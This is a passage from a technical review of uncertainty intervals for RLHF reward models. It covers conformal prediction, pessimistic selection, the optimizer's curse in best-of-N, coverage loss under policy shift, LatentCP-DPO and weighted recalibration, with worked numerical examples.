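| A | 4.0 | 2.7 to 4.9 | 1.9 to 5.7 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.1 to 5.9 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

If the test set contains A and B equally often, both models have 100% coverage and an average width of 3.0. With no misses, their interval scores are also equal. The pessimistic policy chooses A with the first model and earns 4.0, but chooses B with the second and earns 3.0. The first model has a narrow interval on the better response, where the theorem requires it, but averages over all test responses don't show this.

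### Errors that responses share

Separate intervals also omit how the errors of different responses are related. If the scores of A and B each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{1 + 1 - 2\rho}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores response B 0.6 higher than response A, and the error in each score is normal with standard deviation 1. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation 0.45 if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and 1.41 if they are independent. The chance that B is really better is 91% in the first case and 66% in the second. The 90% interval for each response is ± 1.645 in both cases, so a test that treats responses one at a time can't tell the two cases apart.

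Correlation between the errors in two scores matters for pessimism, which ranks options by the lower ends of their intervals. Suppose A has a score of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and B has a score of 5.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lower ends of their 90% intervals are 3.36 and 3.23, so A ranks higher. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.74, and B is better with a probability of about 83%. Comparing the lower ends ignores that when B's score is a large overestimate, A's usually is too.

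An interval for each response's reward relative to a fixed comparison response avoids this, and the pessimism theorem still applies. With standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the half-width falls from 1.645 to 0.74, and the guaranteed limit on the loss falls in the same proportion. With an ensemble, the developer would subtract each member's score for the comparison response before computing the spread. The new intervals must still hold for every response the policies produce.

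Correlation between errors matters even more for a policy's average reward. Over 10,000 responses, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 almost cancel out, and the 90% interval for the average is ± 0.016. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the interval is ± 1.56. The intervals for individual responses can have perfect coverage in both cases.

### Coverage of the chosen response

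Marginal coverage is sufficient when the goal is a minimum payoff that holds 90% of the time, which a cautious decision maker may want instead of knowing how far a policy falls short of the best one. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that prediction sets are the right form of uncertainty for this goal, which economists call optimizing *value at risk*. They also prove that the best way to use a set is the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad.

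Suppose a doctor's prediction set for a patient contains flu and pneumonia. Antibiotics have a utility of 6 for flu and 8 for pneumonia, while rest has 9 for flu and 1 for pneumonia. Under the max-min rule, the doctor chooses antibiotics, which guarantee a utility of at least 6 if the patient has either illness. If the set had contained only flu, the doctor would have chosen rest, with a guaranteed utility of 9. Smaller sets allow higher guarantees. With 90% coverage, at least 90% of patients get at least the guaranteed utility.

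The argument works because the patient has the same illness whichever treatment the doctor picks. With a reward model, however, each response has its own rating, so the choice of response determines which rating counts. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, analyse decisions of this kind, with a separate prediction set $C(x,a)$ for the outcome $Y(a)$ of each action $a$. If the actions are candidate responses and the outcomes are their ratings, the max-min rule is best-of-N selection by the lower bound.

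Zheng and Jin point out that 90% coverage for each action separately doesn't imply 90% coverage for the action that the rule chooses. The ten-response example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a randomly chosen position on each prompt holds the overrated response. Intervals for each of the ten positions then have 90% coverage over prompts, but the rule always chooses the response whose interval misses. The condition that Zheng and Jin propose instead is *policy-coupled coverage*:

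$$\mathbb{P}\big\{Y(\pi_C(X)) \in C(X, \pi_C(X))\big\} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\pi_C$ is the max-min rule applied to the sets themselves. They prove that the rule is then the best choice against the worst distribution consistent with this condition. They also show that well-designed sets lose nothing compared with optimizing the decision directly, and they give a two-stage conformal procedure for building such sets from data. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, it achieved higher utility than existing methods while keeping its coverage.

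The definition is circular, because changing the sets can change the choice, and with it the outcome they must contain. For best-of-N, a developer can easily avoid this circularity by running the selection on calibration prompts, collecting a rating for each winner, and lowering every bound by the same conformal correction. Lowering every bound equally doesn't change which response wins, so the corrected bound holds for at least 90% of winners on new prompts.

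This guarantee holds only for new prompts like the calibration prompts, with candidates from the same policy, the same N and the same selection rule. If the developer trains the policy on the lower bounds, the candidates change and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also concerns only the learned policy's term in the pessimism proof. A lower bound of 1 for every response on a seven-point scale satisfies it but gives no information about how much better another policy would be.

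### LatentCP-DPO: from marginal coverage to a policy guarantee

*LatentCP-DPO* uses marginal coverage and several further assumptions to prove a bound on the trained policy's loss. It builds on DPO and takes its rewards from the policy's density ratios.

The method trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled pairs and uses the rest to build a conformal set of plausible labels for each new pair, such as "the first response wins" or "either could win". With $\gamma = 0.1$, the set contains the actual label at least 90% of the time. The method then converts each label set into a set of reward differences, keeping every difference that gives the label set a probability of at least $1-\gamma/\alpha$ under the Bradley-Terry model. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this threshold is two thirds. If the label set contains only "the first response wins", the first response's reward must be higher by at least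 $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it contains both labels, any difference is possible.

These sets contain the true reward difference for at least 70% of pairs, because labels fall outside their label sets at most 10% of the time. If more than 30% of pairs each had a chance above one third that the label falls outside its label set, the average would exceed 10%. In terms of preference probability, the sets run from 2/3 to 1, from 0 to 1/3, or from 0 to 1. They are wide enough to contain the label whenever the label set does, in line with Barber's theorem.

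If people do not choose as Bradley-Terry assumes, the guarantee weakens. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between the actual preference probability and the one implied by the true rewards. The probability that the set misses is then at most

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$, guaranteed coverage falls from 70% to 55%, and with $\Delta$ above about 0.23 there is no guarantee. For the same $\alpha$, a smaller $\gamma$ makes the guarantee more sensitive to $\Delta$.

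The final policy is trained on unlabelled pairs to maximize the expected log-likelihood under the worst reward difference in each set. For a single pair, the best preference probability is 2/3 if the set favours the first response, 1/3 if it favours the second and 1/2 if it contains both labels. A probability of 1/2 keeps the two responses in the same proportion as in the reference policy, whereas the pessimism of Jin and colleagues would avoid a response just because its reward was uncertain.

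### How much the LatentCP-DPO bounds guarantee

The upper bound assumes that Bradley-Terry is correct, that reward differences are bounded and that the unlabelled pairs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in KL-regularized reward is at most

$$\frac{C\,C_{\text{comp}}}{2\tau}\left[\mathcal{E} + \Psi + \frac{d + \log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{opt}}}\right].$$

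Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the error from using a limited class of policies, $d$ measures the complexity of that class, and $n_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of unlabelled pairs. The coefficient $C_{\text{comp}}$ measures data support, meaning how far small errors on the pairs in the data imply small errors on the responses that the best policy and the candidate policies write. It replaces the requirement that intervals hold for every response. The term $\Psi$ comes from the conformal sets:

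$$\Psi = \min\left\{1,\ \varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon^2)\left(\eta + \gamma + \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{cal}}}\right)\right\}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of pairs whose label set doesn't contain exactly one label and $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the number of calibration pairs. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, $\Psi$ is at least 0.2 even with unlimited calibration data and exactly one label in every set.

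The theorem describes how the loss scales with the amount of data, but the constant $C$ is too large for the bound to usefully limit the size of the loss. If reward differences are at most 1, the formula given for $C$ is at least 27,000. With $\tau = 0.1$, as in the main language-model experiments, and $C_{\text{comp}} = 1$, the bound on the loss is also above 27,000.

The researchers also prove a lower limit on the loss, so some loss can remain however many unlabelled pairs the method uses. Their simplest example has one prompt with two responses. The method can learn only three reward differences, $c$, 0 or $-c$, depending on the label set. With the values above and a maximum difference of 1, $c$ is 0.69. If the true difference is 0.25, the correct preference probability is 0.56, but the policy will end up at 0.67, 0.50 or 0.33. More unlabelled pairs don't help because they contain no information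 about which response people prefer.

This lower limit is positive for any sample size and any sampling outcome, but it can be tiny. With $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 0.00001, roughly a billionth of the upper bound. A more general theorem combines the persistent bias with the error from finite unlabelled data. It applies with probability at least 1/16, and only after a pilot data outcome that may be very rare.

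A synthetic experiment with known rewards shows the same persistent bias, though it is very small there. The pilot policy and the calibration data stayed fixed while the number of unlabelled pairs increased from 128 to about a million. The average loss fell from 0.000566 to 0.0000273, close to the 0.0000266 that the method would reach with unlimited pairs.

The reward sets are also much more conservative than their nominal level. In a test with real prompts, six responses per prompt and artificial rewards, sets with 70% guaranteed coverage contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time. The researchers then violated the assumed choice model by swapping two neighbouring responses in 10% of rankings. Coverage rose slightly, to 98.0%, because the label sets grew. In a separate experiment with the same change, the policy's loss rose by 7.5%, which coverage alone would not have revealed.

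### LatentCP-DPO on language models

The main language-model experiment used Qwen3-8B and Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses. Each prompt had six responses, which allow 720 possible rankings. The researchers trained policies with three random seeds, built conformal sets of rankings from each final policy, and compared average set sizes at equal nominal coverage. The sets from LatentCP-DPO were 2.78% smaller than those from DPO. At about 80% coverage, they contained an average of 301 rankings instead of 311, which is still over 40% of all possible rankings. The two methods ordered pairs of responses correctly 66.6% and 66.5% of the time.

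These results measure how well the policy's implied rewards predict rankings of existing responses, not the quality of the responses the policy writes. They also provide little evidence about how much the reward sets contributed, because the label sets used in training were not very informative. Even at $\gamma = 0.28$, above the 0.20 used for the main results, only 28% of prompts had a set that fixed the order of any two responses.

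LatentCP-DPO looked more useful when some of the training labels were wrong. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, DPO's accuracy on clean test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. Stopping DPO after four passes would have removed most of the difference.

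In an appendix, the researchers used the final Qwen3-8B policies to answer the same 128 Nectar prompts for each of three seeds, then scored the answers with ArmoRM, another reward model. The average overall score was 0.12469 for LatentCP-DPO and 0.12379 for DPO. Across the three individual attributes, the largest difference between the methods was 0.005, for instruction following. The researchers call LatentCP-DPO's scores "slightly higher" and give no confidence intervals, so the experiment provides little evidence that the conformal sets improved the policy's responses.

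## How optimizing the policy lowers coverage

Coverage can fall sharply before any training. Suppose a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, all with the same true reward, and the reward model scores each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The intervals are the score ± 1.645, so each has a 90% chance of containing the true reward. Best-of-16 picks the response with the highest score, which is also the one with the highest error because the true rewards are equal. Its interval contains the true reward only if none of the 16 errors exceeds 1.645, which has probability $0.95^{16} \approx 44\%$. With 64 responses, the probability is $0.95^{64} \approx 4\%$.

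The candidates all come from the distribution on which the developer calibrated the intervals, but the highest-scoring one is not a typical draw from it, because selection favours positive errors. On average, its score is 1.8 too high with 16 candidates and 2.3 too high with 64, although a randomly chosen response would be just as good. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high, an effect that Smith and Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

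Optimization can make the lower bound, which pessimism relies on, fail more often before two-sided coverage drops. With only two candidates, the winner's interval still has exactly 90% coverage, but the true reward falls below the interval in 9.75% of cases, up from 5%, and above it in 0.25%, down from 5%.

### Whether a prior protects the intervals

Smith and Winkler's remedy was Bayesian. Start with a prior distribution for the true rewards, combine it with the scores, and report an interval that contains the true reward with 90% probability given all the scores. If $J$ is the winner and $C_J$ its interval, then

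$$\mathbb{P}(r_J \in C_J) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{P}(r_J \in C_J \mid \text{all scores})\big] = 0.9.$$

The scores determine which response is selected, so knowing that a response was selected adds no information beyond the scores. The interval therefore keeps its coverage for any number of candidates and any selection rule based on the scores.

This argument holds only if the prior matches the distribution of the true rewards. If the prior, like the errors, is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Bayesian interval is half the score, plus or minus 1.16. The table gives its coverage when the true rewards follow this prior and when they all equal 0.

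| True rewards | Interval | One random response | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Score ± 1.645 | 90% | 44% | 4% |
| Standard deviation 1 | Score ± 1.645 | 90% | 69% | 50% |
| Standard deviation 1 | Half the score ± 1.16 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All equal | Half the score ± 1.16 | 98% | 85% | 53% |

Selecting the best response lowers coverage only when the prior is wrong. In that case, the intervals contain the true reward for 98% of held-out responses, which makes them look too wide, but almost half of them miss it when the response is the best of 64.

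A developer could catch this mistake from the spread of the scores, which have a variance of 1 if the true rewards are equal and 2 if they vary as assumed. The tails of the error distribution are harder to check, because the best of 1,000 responses depends on errors that occur about once in 1,000 responses, and a calibration set contains few of those. If some errors are far larger than a normal distribution predicts, the Bayesian calculation treats part of each one as real quality. Training also changes how good the policy's responses are, so a prior that was right at the start becomes outdated.

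### How far coverage can fall

Training changes which responses the policy writes, as well as which one a user sees. Let $w(x,y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the density ratio of a response. If the ratio is 3, a miss on that response counts three times as much. Assuming that the prompts and the intervals stay the same, the *miscoverage* (the share of intervals that miss) is

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(\text{miss}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{miss}\}\big] \le w_{\max}\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{miss}).$$

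Miscoverage can grow by at most a factor of $w_{\max}$, the largest density ratio. For best-of-N, this ratio is at most N, because a response can be selected only if at least one of the N draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw.

For 90% intervals and N = 16, the bound on miscoverage is 160%, which is uninformative. The bound is more useful for finding how much coverage single responses need. If intervals miss for only 0.625% of single responses, they miss for at most 10% of best-of-16 winners. In the example with normal errors, that requires a half-width of 2.73 instead of 1.645. With N = 1,000, the same guarantee requires 99.99% coverage on single responses, and split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to give a finite interval at that level.

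Reinforcement learning can produce much larger density ratios. The KL-regularized optimum weights each response by $\exp(\hat r/\tau)$, so when $\tau = 0.1$ and the scores span a range of 1, the largest ratio can approach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Another bound uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' response probabilities. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies can give to any event. Since a miss is an event, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality relates this distance to the KL divergence:

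$$\text{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats gives $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so this bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to 80%. Over a 500-token response, that is only 0.00004 nats per token.

Pinsker's inequality is somewhat loose here. To raise miscoverage from $a$ to $b$, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least

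$$b \log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

If 10% of intervals miss at the start, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can lower coverage by up to 6.5 percentage points, and a 10-point drop requires at least 0.044 nats. At $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, coverage can fall to zero. The pessimistic policy in the earlier ten-response example has zero coverage at exactly this divergence, because it writes only the response whose interval misses. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-N experiments to about 10 nats, far beyond the point where a bound of this kind stops guaranteeing any coverage.

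These are worst cases, and a policy can move much further without losing any coverage. Suppose the developer picks the shortest of 16 responses instead of the highest-scoring one. The distribution of responses shifts by the same 1.8 nats, but if the reward model's errors are unrelated to length, coverage stays at 90% instead of falling to 44% as it did in the opening example.

### New responses under the same reward rule

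In the mildest kind of shift, called *covariate shift*, the policy produces different responses but the relation between a response and its rating stays the same. The density-ratio and total-variation bounds apply, and the shift is unusually easy to measure because a language model can compute the probability of any response. Methods that recalibrate intervals use these probabilities to reweight the calibration cases.

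Prompts can shift as well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures the total shift by the chi-square divergence (the average squared density ratio, minus one) and splits it into a part due to the prompts and a part due to the policy. A small KL divergence limits only the policy's part, so it doesn't guarantee coverage on a new mix of prompts.

Covariate shift is harmful when the reward model fits the old responses but not the new ones. Suppose the reference policy's answers are 100 to 300 words long, and the longer ones are better. A reward model that is linear in length fits this trend and extends it to answers of 800 words, which people find tedious. More comparisons of short answers reduce the uncertainty in the slope, so the intervals for long answers narrow around the wrong value.

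*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that reward-model parameters estimated from the initial policy's responses are inconsistent for a later policy, meaning that they may not approach the right values no matter how much data the developer collects. The estimated direction of policy improvement is also inconsistent.

### Responses chosen for their errors

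A trained policy's responses depend on the reward model, including its errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this dependence *feedback covariate shift*, in which a model learned from earlier data influences which new cases it will have to predict. For example, researchers may train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose new ones that it predicts will work well.

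The density-ratio bounds still hold if the developer freezes the reward model first and calibrates on separate data that never affect the policy, because the trained policy then doesn't depend on the calibration data. But ordinary covariate shift may make responses whose true reward falls outside the interval either more or less common, while optimization tends to favor responses whose reward the model overestimates.

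The difference also shows up in averages. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning trains one model to make proposals, and a second model predicts each proposal's gain. The paper writes the actual average gain as the predicted average plus a *prediction bias* under the current policy. This bias can change with the policy even when the predictor stays the same. In the opening example, it is zero for single responses and −1.8 for best-of-16.

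The calibration data can also affect the policy through UARM's interval widths, which depend on a threshold set from the calibration labels. A single threshold contains little information about individual errors, so the effect is probably small. It would be larger if the developer used the calibration labels to choose between reward models or added them to the training data.

### A target that changes with the policy

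So far, each response's true reward has stayed fixed, but some reward models predict a quantity that depends on the policy. A *process reward model* scores partial solutions, and its usual target is the probability that a policy will reach the correct answer from that point. When the policy changes, that probability changes even if the partial solution stays the same.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the training labels, $\pi_2$ the policy now in use, and $q^{\pi}(c)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ correctly finishes the partial solution $c$. Then

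$$\hat r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{\hat r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose the process reward model gives a partial solution a score of 0.75, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.85. The original policy finishes the solution correctly 70% of the time, so the interval contains the true value. A weaker policy finishes it correctly 40% of the time, which is outside the interval. Of the resulting error of 0.35, 0.05 comes from the reward model and 0.30 from the change of policy. The density-ratio and total-variation bounds don't account for the change, because they assume that each response keeps its true value. Reweighting the old labels doesn't help either, since they measure the original policy's success.

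To measure the effect, Qiao and colleagues had a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each partial solution 16 times, and compared its success rate with the predicted reward. The predictions were too high on average for held-out problems from a dataset used in training, and even more so for MathVision, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems that the reward model had not seen. Because these figures are total errors, the MathVision result combines the effects of the weaker policy and the unfamiliar problems.

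The main evaluation used a stronger model, InternVL3-8B, to write and finish the solutions. On MathVision, a standard process reward model had a mean squared error of 0.2025, and overestimates accounted for 95% of it (0.1931). The noise from using only 16 attempts can add at most 0.016, which is too little to explain the error.

A weaker policy doesn't fully explain the overestimates either. Qiao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Qwen3-VL-8B, which solves fewer MathVision problems than InternVL3-8B but more on MathVista (70.3% against 65.9%) and on part of MathVerse. The contribution of overestimates to the squared error rose from 0.140 to 0.174 on MathVista and from 0.215 to 0.259 on MathVerse, although the binned calibration error on MathVerse fell. If policy strength were the main cause, the overestimates should have shrunk on both benchmarks. The reward model may also have misjudged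 solutions written in an unfamiliar style.

Having both policies finish the same partial solutions would separate the two terms. The difference between their success rates estimates policy uncertainty without using the reward model. With 1,000 partial solutions and 16 attempts by each policy on each one, the average difference would have a standard error below 0.006.

During reinforcement learning, this part of the error probably has the opposite sign. If training works, the policy finishes more partial solutions correctly than it did when the labels were made, so the old labels are too low. The upper bounds then fail first, and a pessimistic method penalizes partial solutions that the policy has learned to finish.

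### Measured calibration under shift

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model trained on English summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured how often the model preferred the right summary and how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

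| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changes to the responses mattered more than changes to the prompts, which is a problem for policy training because training changes the responses. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words. Small changes to the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. After very large changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. The model's confidence can therefore be more misleading on a moderately unfamiliar response than on gibberish. However, it's unclear whether the original preference labels still apply after very large changes.

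Tests that use translation or random edits measure only ordinary covariate shift, because those changes are not chosen to raise the score. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration on a policy's own responses during training. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers that four other models gave to mathematics problems. They then froze the judge, trained Qwen3-1.7B against it for 100 GRPO steps, and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key that was not given to the judge.

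The judge's expected calibration error on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but read the probability from its next-word predictions. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy throughout training, with no sign of growing overestimates. This is the best evidence here that a judge can stay calibrated during policy training, but it comes from one run of 100 steps, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

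The judge also made selection errors despite good average calibration. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, so best-of-8 would have returned a wrong answer in the other 41% of cases.

Changing the problems worsened the judge's calibration more than training the policy did. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the initial policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and its calibration error rose to 0.11. It still distinguished correct from incorrect answers fairly well.

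A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If that share falls to 17% and nothing else changes, then by Bayes' rule an answer given a probability of 0.50 should get only 0.27. The same reasoning fits the underestimates in the main run, where the share was probably much higher, since the untrained policy already solved 72% of a similar test set. A reward model can therefore become overconfident just because the problems get harder, even if the policy isn't exploiting it.

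These studies measured the calibration of probabilities, while Lee and colleagues measured the coverage of reward intervals during training. They used a toy task in which GPT-2-small picks one of several candidates and the true reward is known. Across the eight methods they compared, average coverage was between 92.6% and 94.4% at a nominal level of 90%. Every method recalculated its intervals at each iteration to account for the changing policy, so the experiment doesn't show how far coverage would have fallen with fixed intervals. The figures are also averages over all of training and all responses, which could hide lower coverage near the end or among the highest-scoring responses.

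## Recalibrating as the policy changes

The simplest way to restore coverage is to label some of the current policy's responses and calibrate again. At 1,000 labels per checkpoint, a training run with 20 checkpoints needs 20,000 labels for calibration alone. Other methods try to use fewer labels by reweighting old ones, adjusting the intervals after each new label, or keeping the policy close to responses that the old labels still represent.

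### Weighted conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction counts every calibration error equally. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each error by its density ratio instead. Let $S_i$ be the error on calibration case $i$, $w_i$ its density ratio and $w(x,y)$ the density ratio of the new response. The interval is the score plus or minus

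$$\hat q(x,y) = \min\Big\{s : \sum_{i:\,S_i \le s} p_i \ge 1-\alpha\Big\}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^n w_j + w(x,y)}.$$

The $p_i$ add up to less than 1. The rest of the weight belongs to the new response's own error, which is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

In the earlier example with nine calibration errors, the half-width of the 80% interval was the eighth smallest error, 1.1. Suppose the responses with the two largest errors, 1.1 and 1.8, have a density ratio of 3, and the other seven and the new response have a ratio of 1. The total weight is then 14, and the errors up to 1.1 account for only 10/14 of it, or 71%. Including the largest error raises this to 93%, so the half-width becomes 1.8. If the new response had a ratio of 4, all nine errors would account for only 13/17 of the weight, or 76%, and the interval would be infinite.

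The interval is infinite whenever the new response accounts for more than a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, which includes its own weight and that of the calibration cases. Density ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so 1,000 calibration cases have a combined weight of about 1,000. A 90% interval is therefore infinite for any response with a density ratio above about 111.

The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on the trained policy's responses, without any new labels, under four conditions:

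- The prompts and the relation between a response and its rating stay the same.
- The calibration labels had no influence on the policy.
- The reference policy could have written every response that the trained policy writes. Sampling methods that exclude unlikely words can break this condition.
- The density ratios are correct.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses the last condition, that a high-dimensional ratio must be known or well approximated. A language model's developer can compute this ratio exactly.

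In other cases, the ratio has to be estimated from data. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones, which requires no ratings. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the ratio is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary 90% intervals had 82.2% coverage. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones. But each input had only five features, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate than it is for text.

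### How far old labels can be reused

Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set, because a few heavily weighted cases determine most of the result. A common approximation for the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}.$$

Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage varied between calibration sets about as much as it did for unweighted intervals calibrated on $n_{\text{eff}}$ cases.

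For best-of-16, a response's density ratio is $16u^{15}$, where $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. The mean squared ratio is $\int_0^1 (16u^{15})^2\,du = 256/31 \approx 8.3$, so 1,000 weighted calibration cases are about as informative as 121 unweighted ones. In the earlier example where all 16 responses were equally good, weighting would widen the intervals from ± 1.645 to about ± 2.48 and raise the winner's coverage from 44% to 90%. But the standard deviation of realized coverage would be about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 unweighted cases.

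The KL divergence limits the effective sample size for any policy. Averaging $w^2$ over the reference policy's responses is the same as averaging $w$ over the trained policy's, and the average of a quantity is at least the exponential of its average logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] \ge \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]\big) = \exp\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

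The effective size is therefore at most about $n\exp(-D_{\text{KL}})$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Most that 1,000 old labels can be worth | Fewest old labels worth 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 905 | 111 |
| 1 | 368 | 272 |
| 2.3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 7 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.2 million |

A developer with 1,000 old labels can reweight them instead of collecting new ones until the policy has drifted about 2 nats. Each further 2.3 nats of drift requires at least ten times as many old labels. At the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-N, 100 new labels are more useful than a million old ones. Reweighting is most useful between neighbouring checkpoints. If the policy has moved 0.1 nats since the developer last collected labels, those labels may keep up to 90% of their value.

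The effective size calculated from an actual calibration set can be misleading, since the formula never gives less than 1. If the set contains none of the responses that the trained policy now prefers, the weights may all be small and similar, which makes the effective size large. The developer can detect this from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be far below it.

### Predicting the rating before seeing the response

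Off-policy conformal prediction uses data from one policy to predict the outcomes of another. In a contextual bandit, where each context calls for a single decision, the usual target is the outcome of the new policy's next decision. For a language model, the target is the rating of the trained policy's next response to a prompt, predicted without seeing the response.

The weight for this target depends on the prompt and the rating $r$, not on the response:

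$$w(x,r) = \frac{p_{\pi}(r \mid x)}{p_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\Big|\, x, r\right].$$

Averaging the density ratios of all responses that would get the same rating can only increase the effective sample size. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and on each prompt the reference policy is right 40% of the time and the trained policy 60%. Right answers then get a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones 0.67, so 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 857, even if the wording of the answers has shifted by 10 nats.

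The weight is hard to estimate because the two policies' probabilities aren't enough. The developer also needs to know how ratings depend on responses, which the reward model is meant to predict. If the reward model overrates the new responses, high ratings will seem more common under the trained policy than they are, and the interval will be too high. Estimating the average density ratio directly from the calibration cases avoids using the reward model, but the estimate still depends on the same few heavily weighted responses. These intervals are also the same for every response to a prompt, so a pessimistic method can't use them to choose between responses.

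In tasks with several decisions, the density ratio is a product with one factor per decision, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. A 500-token response has 500 factors. If these were independent, each with a mean square of 1.01, the mean square of the product would be $1.01^{500} \approx 145$, and 1,000 weighted labels would be about as informative as 7 unweighted ones. Intervals for the reward from only the next few decisions need fewer factors, but that reward is a different target from the reward for the whole task.

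### When the calibration data shaped the policy

A developer with few labels may want to use the same ones to train the reward model and calibrate its intervals. The calibration errors then come from cases the model has already fitted. The labels have also influenced which responses the policy writes, a problem called feedback covariate shift. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) handle this shift by working out what training would have produced with different data.

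For each candidate rating of the new response, the method removes each labelled case $i$ in turn, puts the new response with the candidate rating in its place, and retrains the model. The retrained model gives the error on case $i$ and the distribution of responses that would have followed. The density ratio under that distribution is the weight of case $i$. The final set contains every candidate rating whose error is not unusually large compared with the weighted errors.

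This method guarantees 90% coverage over repeated draws of the training data and the new response, as long as training doesn't depend on the order of the data. It needs no separate calibration labels, but with 1,000 labelled cases and 50 candidate ratings it takes about 50,000 training runs. A shortcut reduces this to 1,001 runs for ridge regression and Gaussian processes, but no such shortcut exists for a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

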